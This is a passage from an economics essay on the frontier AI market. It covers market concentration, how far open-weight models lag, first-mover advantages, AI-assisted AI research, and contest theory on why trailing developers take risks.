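Even with these flaws, the quarterly figures allow a rough check on concentration. At face value, Anthropic and OpenAI took in $27 billion between them. If all other developers together had earned $19.5 billion, Anthropic would have had 36.6 percent of the market and OpenAI 21.5 percent. Those two shares alone would contribute about 1,800 to the HHI, which is the threshold for high concentration. The market would therefore fall below the threshold only if the rest of the industry earned nearly $20 billion a quarter, spread over many small firms. Google is the main unknown, because it sells much of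 its business AI inside its office software and cloud contracts. A large share for Google would push the index up again.

### Drawing the market more narrowly or more widely

ChatGPT is probably still well ahead of Google's Gemini among consumers. In August 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users and the Gemini app had more than 1 billion monthly users, according to *Anthropic*, the research firm Sacra's profile of that company. The monthly count includes people who opened the app only once that month. Most of these users pay nothing. OpenAI has a little over 100 million paying users, roughly one for every ten people who use ChatGPT in a week, and businesses now bring in about half of its revenue.

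Anthropic leads in sales to businesses. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimates that Anthropic receives 55 percent of what companies spend on language models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a company's own software call a model. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it benefits if people think Anthropic is winning. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026), an opinion article in Fortune, cites the figure and adds that it is close to double OpenAI's share. If that's right, these two shares alone give an HHI of about 3,800.

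Ramp issues company cards and can see which AI firms its customers pay, so its payment records offer a check from a source without Menlo's stake. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's share of paying business customers rose from 16.7 to 30.6 percent in one quarter, while OpenAI's fell from 36.8 to 35.2 percent. Its *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), which used transactions from more than 70,000 American businesses, found that Anthropic was ahead by July.

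Ramp's data support Menlo's finding on who leads but can't confirm its 55 percent figure, because they count customers rather than dollars. Spending varies widely among Ramp's AI customers, from a median of $11.95 per employee per month to more than $7,400 for the top 1 percent. Of the businesses that use either Anthropic or OpenAI, 52 percent use both.

The market is more concentrated within particular uses than it is overall. On OpenRouter in 2025, programming, health and marketing each had an HHI between 3,000 and 5,000. Translation came close to 8,000, about the level of a market where one firm has 89 percent and another has 11 percent. The index for all uses together was much lower because different developers led in different fields. At the end of the year, Google was first in just over half of the categories. Programmers had mostly preferred Anthropic until xAI released a fast, cheap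 coding model in August.

OpenRouter's users are disproportionately young start-ups, and programming makes up nearly half of their usage, so Demirer and colleagues warn against treating shares on OpenRouter as shares of the whole market. The shares are also measured in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, whose prices vary widely. People optimising websites for search engines paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, while people translating text paid $0.17. In one week of August 2026, OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth, although Anthropic had far more revenue than OpenAI that quarter.

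The markets where developers buy computing power are even more concentrated. According to figures the OECD cites, Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics chips in 2023, and the three largest cloud companies had 74 percent of the cloud market. Even if those three had equal shares, the cloud market's HHI would be just above 1,800.

| Market | What the shares measure | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| All language models, early 2026 | Unspecified proxies | 2,086 |
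| Business spending through APIs, 2026 | Spending, estimated by an investor in Anthropic | about 3,800 |
| Programming on OpenRouter, 2025 | Tokens | 3,000 to 5,000 |
| Translation on OpenRouter, 2025 | Tokens | nearly 8,000 |
| Cloud computing, 2023 | Share of the global market | at least 1,825 |
| Graphics chips, 2023 | Share of the market | at least 8,100 |

Much of what customers pay for models goes to these suppliers. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58 percent of its revenue. The companies also have financial ties to one another. Google competes with Anthropic, owns part of it, and has a contract worth at least $121 billion to host its models. The OECD expects the risks to competition to grow, partly because a cloud provider can favour its own models or bundle them with other products.

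### How far behind are the open-weight models?

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, estimated this gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), using Artificial Analysis's benchmark scores. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap varies by skill. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

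Customers have so far not moved to open models as much as prices would suggest, even though a lag of three months seems to give the leaders very little protection. On OpenRouter, open models' share of tokens rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December as use of xAI's closed models grew rapidly. If open models cost on average a tenth as much per token as closed ones, a quarter of the tokens would account for only about 3 percent of spending.

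Demirer and colleagues suggest two explanations. Benchmarks may miss real differences in ability, or customers may value open models less because of weaker brands, privacy worries and less support. Open-weight developers would find the second problem easier to overcome. American computing companies already offer Kimi K3 on terms that keep data in the United States, and the programming tool Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier version of Kimi. Revenue from Composer 2.5 counts as Cursor's, so revenue figures for open-weight developers understate how much their models compete with closed ones.

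### A few leaders that keep changing places

The data fit a market led by a few developers whose ranking keeps changing. In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI had revenue of roughly $3.8 billion and Anthropic $1.4 billion. A year later Anthropic was well ahead, and the difference in accounting is too small to explain the reversal. Among Ramp's customers, the leading developer changed in the first half of 2026.

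The technical leader has changed more often. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each held the top score for about a year. Since April 2024, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have taken the lead from one another, often by small margins. On OpenRouter, Anthropic had half of all usage in early 2025, and Google had just over 40 percent by the middle of the year. After August, xAI took a large share from both. By December, the ten most popular models accounted for about 60 percent of usage, and none of them had existed in February.

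That last figure exaggerates how insecure the companies' positions are, because developers often replace their own models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose, while usage of OpenAI's and Google's main models hardly changed. A list of the top models can therefore change completely while the same three or four companies stay at the top.

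Evidence on how readily customers switch is mixed. Ramp says the market has little lock-in, and some large buyers have moved. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, shifted much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Such moves can hurt Anthropic, whose five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. But a firm that uses two suppliers may not be ready to leave either. Among firms that used more than one model on Microsoft's cloud in June 2025, most did over 90 percent of their work with one of them. Most of the models available there came from OpenAI, so many of those firms were probably trying out different versions from the same developer.

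Newcomers that break into the leading group may not stay there. DeepSeek reached 20 percent of OpenRouter usage in mid-2025 before falling back. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been more durable.

Pejic thinks the group will soon shrink. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion and raised $107 billion, including a private sale of shares. Pejic argues that investors will now compare OpenAI with a larger competitor that loses far less money, that OpenAI will struggle to raise as much, and that only Anthropic and Google will be able to keep up. The argument depends on money leading directly to better models, and on investors losing patience with OpenAI, which they had not done by November. OpenAI had postponed its own offering until 2027, but it was completing a private round at a $1.25 trillion valuation and had already received the first $11 billion. Its revenue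 was growing slightly faster than Anthropic's, and its adjusted loss per dollar of revenue had fallen from $1.50 to $1.09 in three months.

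## Is coming first worth much more than coming second?

The value of coming first depends on how much more the leading developer earns each month and how many months it stays ahead. When developers keep overtaking one another, each may gain very little from leading, or a great deal for a short time. Suppose the best model earns $500 million a month more than the second-best. If the runner-up catches up after three months, first place is worth $1.5 billion. If the lead lasts forever, it brings in $6 billion a year, which is worth about $60 billion today to investors who want a 10 percent annual return. That is forty times as much, so the case for an enormous prize depends mainly on how long a lead lasts.

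### How pioneers fare in other industries

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery set out the standard account in "First-Mover Advantages" (1988). A pioneer can gain from experience and patents, from claiming scarce assets early, and from customers who find it hard or expensive to switch. But followers can copy the pioneer's work cheaply, wait to see what customers want, and adopt newer technology while the pioneer is still committed to the old.

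Early studies suggested that pioneers usually did well, but those studies relied on surveys of surviving firms. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis tried to remove this bias in "Pioneer Advantage" (1993) by reconstructing the history of 50 product categories from reports published at the time. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and the average market share for pioneers was about 10 percent. The firms that led early in a market's growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer and were much more successful in the long run. For example, Chux disposable nappies had been on sale for decades before Pampers, which many people think of as the first.

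AI has followed this pattern so far, since Anthropic is younger than OpenAI and now has more revenue. But Golder and Tellis studied who entered first, while the argument about AI is mostly about who has the best model. An AI developer can also use its models to build their successors, an advantage the maker of Chux nappies did not have.

### What the best model earns today

In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare Claude Opus 4.6, which cost $25 per million output tokens, with MiniMax M2.5, a popular Chinese open-weight model that cost $1.15. This 22-fold difference is between a frontier model and a cheap one some way behind, so it is weak evidence of how much more the leader can charge than the runner-up.

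Suppose a customer values a batch of work at $30 if the best model does it and $26 if the second-best does, and each model costs $10 to run. If the runner-up cuts its price to $10, the customer gains $16 by buying from it. The leader can then charge at most $14, which leaves the customer with the same $16. The leader makes only $4 of the $20 of value its model creates, and the customer gets the rest. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect customers to get most of the benefit across the industry.

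The runner-up has less reason to cut its price that far when a chip shortage keeps it from serving everyone who wants its model. Both developers might then charge $20 or more. That would raise their profits a lot, but it wouldn't necessarily make first place much more valuable than second.

Early customers make coming first worth more only if they stay. Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that they will, because a company that calls a model through an API can change supplier by editing a configuration setting, and it keeps its own data. They argue from how easy switching should be, without data on how many customers leave, and they give little weight to habit and know-how. Still, OpenAI's early mass audience did not keep it ahead of Anthropic in revenue.

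Feedback from users might also make coming first more valuable, as it did when Google beat Microsoft in search. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think AI developers will find this hard to repeat, because corporate customers usually forbid developers to train on their data, and because the difference in scale between frontier developers and open-weight ones is much smaller than Google's lead over Microsoft was. They accept that programming may be an exception. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes coding agents as both an enormous source of revenue and the tool that is accelerating AI research, so a lead in programming could bring a developer both more revenue and faster research.

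### Cheaper capital and better staff

A developer that investors admire can raise money on much better terms. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026, when it raised $30 billion, according to figures collected in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026). It gave up about 8 percent of the company for that money. At the earlier valuation, it would have had to give up nearly half of the company to raise the same sum.

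The leader has a much smaller fundraising advantage over a close rival than over a distant one. At the valuations of November 2026, $1.5 trillion for Anthropic and $1.25 trillion for OpenAI, Anthropic's owners would give up about 2.0 percent of their company to raise $30 billion, and OpenAI's owners about 2.4 percent. The owners of a developer well outside the leading pair would have to give up a far larger share, if it could raise the money at all.

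Grogan thinks these valuations reflect circular financing more than quality. A cloud company invests in a developer, which spends the money on that company's cloud, and the price of each funding round becomes the starting point for the next. If so, cheap capital goes to developers with rich cloud partners, who may not have the best models. But Grogan was writing in March 2026 and expected the arrangement to collapse. Eight months later, Anthropic's share offering raised money from the public at nearly four times the February valuation, which circular deals with cloud companies can't easily explain.

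Leading developers also attract better staff. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while those at DeepSeek earn between $100,000 and $200,000, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The ratio is still about two to one after adjusting for the cost of living. But staff can leave and take their knowledge with them. Researchers have moved both from OpenAI to smaller developers such as Mistral and in the other direction.

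Each of these advantages seems to depend more on being in the leading group than on being first within it. For the gap between first and second to be much larger, something would have to make a small lead grow.

### AI that does AI research

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues imagine a leading company whose AI agents speed up its own research while its rivals trail by several months. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that some economic models predict automated research could compress many years of progress into months. On this view, the first developer to achieve recursive self-improvement could gain a permanent lead.

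OpenAI has published two reports on how much research its agents do. The first, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

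The second report followed in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the main results:

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Agent-workdays per researcher per day | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |
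| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | just over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |

In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's staff for three months of access to frontier agents.

The rise in success rates overstates how much the agents improved if researchers also learned which tasks to give them, and OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed. Running time is not a measure of useful work, because an agent can run for many hours and produce nothing useful. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running models.

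People still supply most of the direction. In the September data, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a human to intervene at least once, and agents did very little high-level planning. This may be changing. The researchers OpenAI interviewed said that people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

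The best outside evidence comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The 1.9 estimate depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

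AI probably does speed up AI research substantially, but OpenAI and Anthropic both benefit, so the speedup does not put either one ahead of the other.

### How a three-month lead could grow

Suppose a leader is three months ahead of two rivals. One rival improves as fast as the leader, and the other improves 20 percent more slowly, so each month it makes 0.8 months' worth of the leader's progress.

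| Months from now | Lead over the equally fast rival | Lead over the slower rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| 6 | 3.0 months | 4.2 months |
| 12 | 3.0 months | 5.4 months |
| 18 | 3.0 months | 6.6 months |
| 24 | 3.0 months | 7.8 months |

After two years, the slower rival would need nearly ten months to reach the leader's level at that time. If imitation instead let a rival improve 20 percent faster than the leader, it would catch up in 15 months.

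METR's estimates give a rough idea of what could make a rival 20 percent slower. If AI assistance accounts for 80 percent of the rise in Anthropic's speed from 1.0 to 1.9, it adds about 0.72, and without it the speed would be about 1.18. A rival that got only half as much help from AI would progress at 1.54, which is 19 percent slower than 1.9. But for that to happen, the rival's own models, or the ones it could buy, would have to be much less useful for research than Anthropic's. OpenAI's results make that unlikely for the closest competitor.

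If two developers follow the same path, and each one's speed depends only on how good its own AI is, acceleration widens the gap in ability but not the leader's lead in time. A rival three months behind stays exactly three months behind, however fast the two are moving. But if both speeds double every year, a three-month lead that equals about three months' worth of progress today will equal about twelve months' worth in two years, measured at today's pace.

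Even a three-month lead could make coming first much more valuable. Customers might pay far more for a model that can do a whole new class of work than for one that is only slightly better, even if a rival will match it in three months. Those months might also be enough for the leader to sign long contracts or make discoveries that it could patent. The lead would lengthen only if the leader had something the rival lacked, such as more chips or better models that it kept to itself.

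### Chips, slow experiments and imitation

Research involves a lot of waiting for experiments, so a leader whose research AI is twice as fast as its rival's can end up finishing projects only slightly faster. Suppose a project takes ten days: people spend six writing code and studying results, and experiments take the other four. If the rival's AI does the human part ten times faster than people, the project takes 4.6 days. If the leader's AI does it twenty times faster, the project takes 4.3 days, which makes the leader only 7 percent faster than its rival.

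More chips would shorten the experiments or let more of them run at once, so computing power may matter more as AI takes over the other work. OpenAI expects this, and notes that its researchers ran a record number of experiments in August partly because they had more computing power. Computing power would limit progress less if AI learned to choose better experiments. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

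Followers can also copy the leader. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, several developers matched it within months, some of them with a fraction of the training computation.

Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, which is roughly what many Chinese and open-weight developers face. A follower that learns of a new method still has to train a model with it, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Leaders can also copy followers. Distillation helps followers most, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its interactions with Claude, when about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. Epoch AI guesses that this reduces a tenfold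 disadvantage severalfold but doesn't remove it.

A leader could block distillation by keeping its best model for its own research, which would also deny rivals a useful research tool. But it would give up the sales that help pay for chips, and a less cautious competitor might take its customers.

### Could one developer pull away?

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, analyses when an early lead grows and when it fades. It models competition between two national blocs, though the same forces can operate between firms. The model tracks the gaps between the two sides in technology and in deployment, meaning how widely each side uses its AI. Better technology leads to wider use, which generates experience and money that improve the technology, so a lead can grow. The follower can narrow it through imitation and investment.

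Leaving out hardware limits and any constant advantage, the yearly changes are:

change in technology gap = −(*a* × technology gap) + (*b* × deployment gap)

change in deployment gap = (*c* × technology gap) − (*d* × deployment gap)

Here *a* and *d* are the rates at which the follower catches up, and *b* and *c* are the strengths of the feedback. The gaps grow if *b* × *c* is larger than *a* × *d*. Suppose catching up removes 30 percent of each gap every year, so *a* × *d* is 0.09. If *b* and *c* are both 0.2, their product is 0.04, and two equal gaps shrink by 10 percent a year. If both are 0.4, their product is 0.16, and the gaps grow by 10 percent a year.

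Ordinary feedback from customers and revenue can therefore be enough to create a lasting lead, even without recursive self-improvement. Self-improvement would make the lead harder to reverse, because better technology would directly produce better technology. Sytsma finds that the follower then has little chance of reversing the trend once it is well established. In thousands of simulations with different assumptions, some leads faded and others compounded until the leader dominated.

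Catching up is probably easier for a firm than for a country. A rival can hire the leader's staff, rent the same chips and often buy the leader's product. Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, which makes a lead in AI worth far more than it is today. The study shows that a runaway lead is possible, but the actual strength of the feedback between firms is unknown.

### Who profits if models become commodities?

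Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the developers are making the wrong bet. They describe model developers as squeezed between customers who can leave immediately and suppliers that face little competition. The best model might be extremely useful and still earn its developer very little.

Their argument about suppliers is the most concrete. All the developers need advanced chips, whatever their rank. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of these chips, has limited capacity on its N3 production process. AI chips used 9 percent of N3 output in 2025 and are forecast to use 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027. Nvidia and the large cloud companies have long contracts for this capacity, and newcomers cannot quickly get such contracts.

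Garicano and Saa-Requejo also argue that better models add little value in most organisations. A tax authority could already use AI to find suspicious returns, but an official must legally justify every decision against a taxpayer and defend it on appeal. A better model would not remove that work. They compare AI to electronic health records, on which the US government spent $27 billion from 2009. More than a decade later, doctors were spending about half their day filling in the records. If reorganising work is the hard part of using AI, the firms that do it well will keep much of the benefit, whichever model they use.

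Grogan also argues that pre-training gives no lasting protection against competitors, because it relies mainly on public text and published methods. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less pre-training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because later stages of training had become a better way to improve the model. Manidis and Roberts (2026) draw on history in *The Commanding Heights*, noting that Gutenberg went bankrupt and that the people who made the great railway fortunes never built a locomotive.

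These arguments are stronger on who gets most of the value than on the gap between first and second place. Garicano and Saa-Requejo say that developers must put every dollar back into the next training run because rivals catch up with any developer that slows down. They cite EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. It spent its scanner revenue trying to stay ahead, and by 1980 it needed a rescue. A firm in that position makes little profit but would lose a great deal by falling behind, so coming first can still be worth much more than coming second.

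The claim that models are already interchangeable is also too strong. Grogan says open-weight models have reached frontier performance, but the best of them were still about three months behind in December 2026. Garicano and Saa-Requejo themselves observe that Meta and xAI struggle to keep up with the frontier despite almost unlimited resources, which would be odd if anyone with money could make an equivalent product. When prices fell, many customers moved to better models, so they evidently thought the improvement was worth paying for.

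*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) treats the outcome as open and describes four possible markets. They differ in whether models become interchangeable and in how much capital they take to build.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who does well, besides chip and computing companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Little | Makers and distributors of applications |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | A great deal | Owners of infrastructure, with an opening for application makers |
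| Specialized Frontiers | No, in specialised fields | Little | Firms with private data and close ties to an industry |
| Big AI | No | A great deal | A few frontier developers |

According to Gahntz, only the Big AI scenario would justify the valuations of today's frontier developers. In the two scenarios with interchangeable models, finishing first would not stay valuable for long. Specialized Frontiers would offer many smaller prizes, and the winner in medicine might be far behind in law. Even Big AI is a winner-take-most market, where the main reward would go to every developer that stayed in the leading group, unless self-improvement allowed one of them to leave the others behind.

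Gahntz gives no probabilities. The market in late 2026 looks most like Big AI, with high capital costs and customers who pay extra for the newest models. But it has looked that way for only a few years, and a three-month lead is a weak basis for expecting decades of profit.

### What developers and investors believe

A developer decides how fast to go based on the prize it expects, so one that overestimates the prize will race just as hard as if its estimate were correct.

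A developer can place a high expected value on coming first even if it thinks an enormous prize is unlikely. Suppose it believes there is a 90 percent chance that models will become commodities and first place will be worth $5 billion, and a 10 percent chance that self-improvement will make first place worth $1,000 billion. The expected value is $104.5 billion, of which $100 billion comes from the unlikely case. If evidence for commoditisation led the developer to raise the 90 percent to 95, the expected value would still be about $55 billion.

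Developers behave as if helping a competitor would hurt them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. A firm would do this if it thought a lead in automated research was valuable, though companies in most industries guard useful secrets.

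It is harder to tell how much more investors expect first place to be worth than second. The valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI are close together, which could mean either that investors expect second place to be worth nearly as much as first, or that they expect one company to win almost everything and can't tell which. Suppose the winner will be worth $2.5 trillion and the loser $0.25 trillion, a gap of $2.25 trillion. If Anthropic has a 56 percent chance of winning, it is worth about $1.5 trillion today and OpenAI about $1.25 trillion, which matches the actual figures. The same valuations also fit a gap of only $0.25 trillion, if investors are certain that Anthropic will win.

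When developers disagree about how much coming first is worth, the one with the highest estimate has the most reason to spend and to hurry. Its rivals must then keep up or risk dropping out of the leading group, even if they think the estimate is wrong. A few years of poor profits might convince a developer that it had overestimated price premiums or customer loyalty. They would do less to change its mind if it expected the prize to come from automated research, because it would already expect most of the reward to arrive later.

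## How do lopsided rewards change the risks a firm takes?

Suppose a developer trails a rival whose model has a quality of 11. A safe method would give the developer's next model a quality of 10. A gamble would give it a quality of 20 with probability 0.3, and would otherwise produce a useless model with a quality of 0. The gamble is worse on average, with an expected quality of 0.3 × 20 = 6.

If the two developers split 100 in proportion to quality, the safe method also earns more:

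safe method: 100 × 10 / (10 + 11) ≈ 48

gamble: 0.3 × 100 × 20 / (20 + 11) ≈ 19

If the better model takes the whole 100, the safe method earns nothing, because 10 is less than 11. The gamble earns 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average. A good model that comes second now earns no more than a complete failure, so the developer loses nothing by risking failure.

Less extreme rewards can still favour the gamble. Suppose first place pays 80 and second place pays 20 as long as the model works. The safe method then earns 20 and the gamble earns 24 on average. If the rewards are 70 and 30, the safe method earns 30 and the gamble 21. The two methods earn the same when first place pays about 77 and second place about 23. So in a winner-take-most market, a developer comfortably in second place may have good reason to be cautious, while one about to fall out of the leading group has good reason to gamble.

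Most economic theory about contests and research deals with financial risk, such as the risk that an experimental training run wastes a few billion dollars but endangers nobody. To cover safety, the theory must also include harm to outsiders.

### Contests that reward luck

Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen published the standard theory of contests in 1981. In their model, an employer pays workers by rank, and each worker's output depends on effort and luck. A bigger pay gap between ranks makes everyone work harder.

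*Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) models competing workers who choose both how hard to work and how much their output varies. In the only equilibrium, they take too much risk and make little effort, because luck weakens the connection between effort and rank. An extra half-point of effort will often decide who wins if luck can change a worker's output by up to 1 point, but it hardly matters if luck can change it by up to 100 points. Two equal workers each win half the time whether they both work hard or both rely on luck, and relying on luck takes less effort.

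In Hvide's model, workers take maximal risk and make no effort however large the gap between the prizes, according to *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024), a paper on risk-taking in contests. A smaller prize would not make them more careful. The trailing developer likewise prefers the gamble whether the prize is 100 or 1, as long as it loses nothing by failing.

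Hvide's remedy is to give the top prize to the worker whose output is the most moderate. An employer could perhaps do that, but customers will not pay the most for an average AI model. Hvide's prediction of low effort also fits AI badly, since frontier developers spend enormous sums on research. His model is therefore more useful for explaining why contestants are drawn to risk than for predicting everything they do.

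### Leaders play safe and laggards gamble

The leader in the example has the opposite incentive from its rival. If the rival gambles, the leader wins 70 percent of the time by keeping its model of quality 11. If the leader took the same gamble, it would win only half the time, assuming a coin toss settled ties.

Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader in a race that goes on indefinitely chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* models innovation in two stages. In that model, the follower is also more likely to choose the riskier path, the leader invests more, and both firms compete harder in the later stage. Field studies mostly show the same pattern of risk-taking, though one found that leading fund managers took more risk than those behind them.

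A laggard may also choose a method simply because it differs from the leader's. Suppose the leader's method works with probability 0.6, and when both firms use it, it works for both or for neither. A laggard that copies the leader can then never overtake it. Suppose another method works with a probability of only 0.4, independently of the leader's. A laggard that uses it overtakes the leader when its own method works and the leader's fails, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of the time. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) shows that laggards choose less promising paths for this reason, so the leader's advantage tends to grow.

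Firms that are nearly level may all gamble. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) studies a contest in which two firms' choices affect how much the lead fluctuates but not which way it moves on average. Patient firms play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Under a further condition, both take risks when neither is far ahead, and one of them soon becomes dominant. This could happen if two level firms earned 40 each, but a dominant firm would earn 100 and the other nothing. An even chance of dominance is worth 50 on average, so both firms would rather gamble than stay level.

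Frontier AI looks more like this close contest than one with a clear leader, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have repeatedly overtaken one another. On this reasoning, the leaders would gamble only if dominance were worth more than twice as much as sharing the lead. Dominance might be worth that much if AI research produced a lasting lead, but this is less likely if rivals keep catching up within months.

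### Do research races produce too much risk?

A gamble that lowers a firm's average quality can still be good for society, because customers can all use whichever model turns out best. If the trailing developer plays safe, the best model has a quality of 11. If it gambles, the expected quality of the best model is

0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 11 = 13.7

So society gains 2.7 from the gamble, provided failure harms nobody.

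Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, ask whether competing firms take too much risk. In their model, society benefits only from the better of two results, and the winner receives the full value of its own result. The gamble would then be worth 0.3 × 20 = 6 to the trailing developer, but society would gain only 0.3 × (20 − 11) = 2.7, because it would have had a model of quality 11 anyway. If the gamble cost an extra 4, the developer would take it and society would be worse off.

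Firms that start out equal can have the same problem. In Dasgupta and Maskin's example, one firm's project is equally likely to produce any quality between 4 and 5. The other firm can choose an identical project or one that is equally likely to produce any quality between 3 and 6. Both options average 4.5. Choosing the wider range raises that firm's expected reward by 0.28 and lowers its rival's by 0.06. The firm would therefore pay up to 0.28 extra for the riskier project, slightly more than the 0.22 that society gains from it.

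In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, firms take too much risk only if very good results are not too rare. The exact condition is that a result 1 percent better is less than 1 percent rarer. They also find that competing firms spend too much on research and choose projects that are too similar. They call the winner-take-all assumption an idealisation.

Economists disagree about how general the result is. *Is the Market Biased Against Risky R&D?* (Klette and de Meza, 1986) finds that a winner-take-all patent race is never safer than is best for society, and may be riskier, if invention dates are distributed symmetrically around their average. This contradicted earlier work by Dasgupta and Stiglitz. *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986) finds that the difference between private and social risk depends on skewness, which is roughly whether unusually early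 or unusually late results are more extreme. In that model, neither firms nor society prefer similar or dissimilar projects for their own sake.

Firms can also take too little risk. *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios* (Cabral, 1994) concludes that competition has this effect. One possible reason is that the winner collects only part of the value of a very large breakthrough. Suppose the trailing developer could instead take a longer shot that gives a quality of 60 with a probability of 0.2. If the prize is 100 however good the winning model is, the original gamble is worth 30 and the longer shot only 20, so the developer prefers the original gamble. But the longer shot would raise the expected quality of the best model from 13.7 to 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 11 = 20.8. The developer therefore takes too little risk for society, even in a winner-take-all market. *Why Entrepreneurs Choose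 Risky R&D Projects* (Färnstrand Damsgaard, Norbäck and colleagues, 2017) likewise argues that entrepreneurs' research is risky but still not risky enough.

A firm may prefer risky research even when it has no rivals. Grossman and Shapiro (1986), in *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs*, find that a firm always prefers the riskier of two projects with the same expected difficulty. Suppose finishing a project brings in 12. If it will certainly cost 10, the profit is 2. If the cost is equally likely to be 5 or 15, and the firm can cheaply find out which before it spends the money, it can abandon the project when the cost is 15. Its expected profit is then half of 7, or 3.5. A developer that pursues risky research is therefore not necessarily responding to a lopsided prize.

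In these theories, two firms competing for a prize might try too many long shots or too few, depending on how the prize grows with the size of the breakthrough. The theories therefore give no general reason to think that AI research is too bold. The argument that firms take too much risk is much stronger when others bear the losses from their failures.

### Gambling with lenders' money

Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained in 1976 how debt can give a firm's owners a reason to prefer risk. Suppose that in the earlier market, where developers split 100 in proportion to quality, the trailing developer owes lenders 45 and has no other assets.

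| | Safe method | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected revenue | 47.6 | 19.4 |
| Expected payment to lenders | 45.0 | 13.5 |
| Expected amount left for owners | 2.6 | 5.9 |

The owners more than double their expected return by choosing the risky method, which brings in less than half as much as the safe one. If it succeeds, they keep whatever is left after repaying the debt, and if it fails, the lenders bear most of the loss. So the developer gambles even though second place pays nearly half the revenue. If it had no debt, its owners would prefer the safe method.

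Lenders can anticipate this and may charge more interest or write limits into the loan. The firm also has to consider future borrowing. Berg and Heider (2024), in *Leverage and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, find a U-shaped relationship between debt and risk-taking in their model and in American and European data. Firms with moderate debt avoid risk because they want to be able to borrow later without compensating lenders for possible bankruptcy. A firm with very heavy debt has little of that ability left to protect. More borrowing therefore doesn't always lead to more risk-taking, though a developer close to insolvency is in much the same position as the one in the table.

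### When a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes

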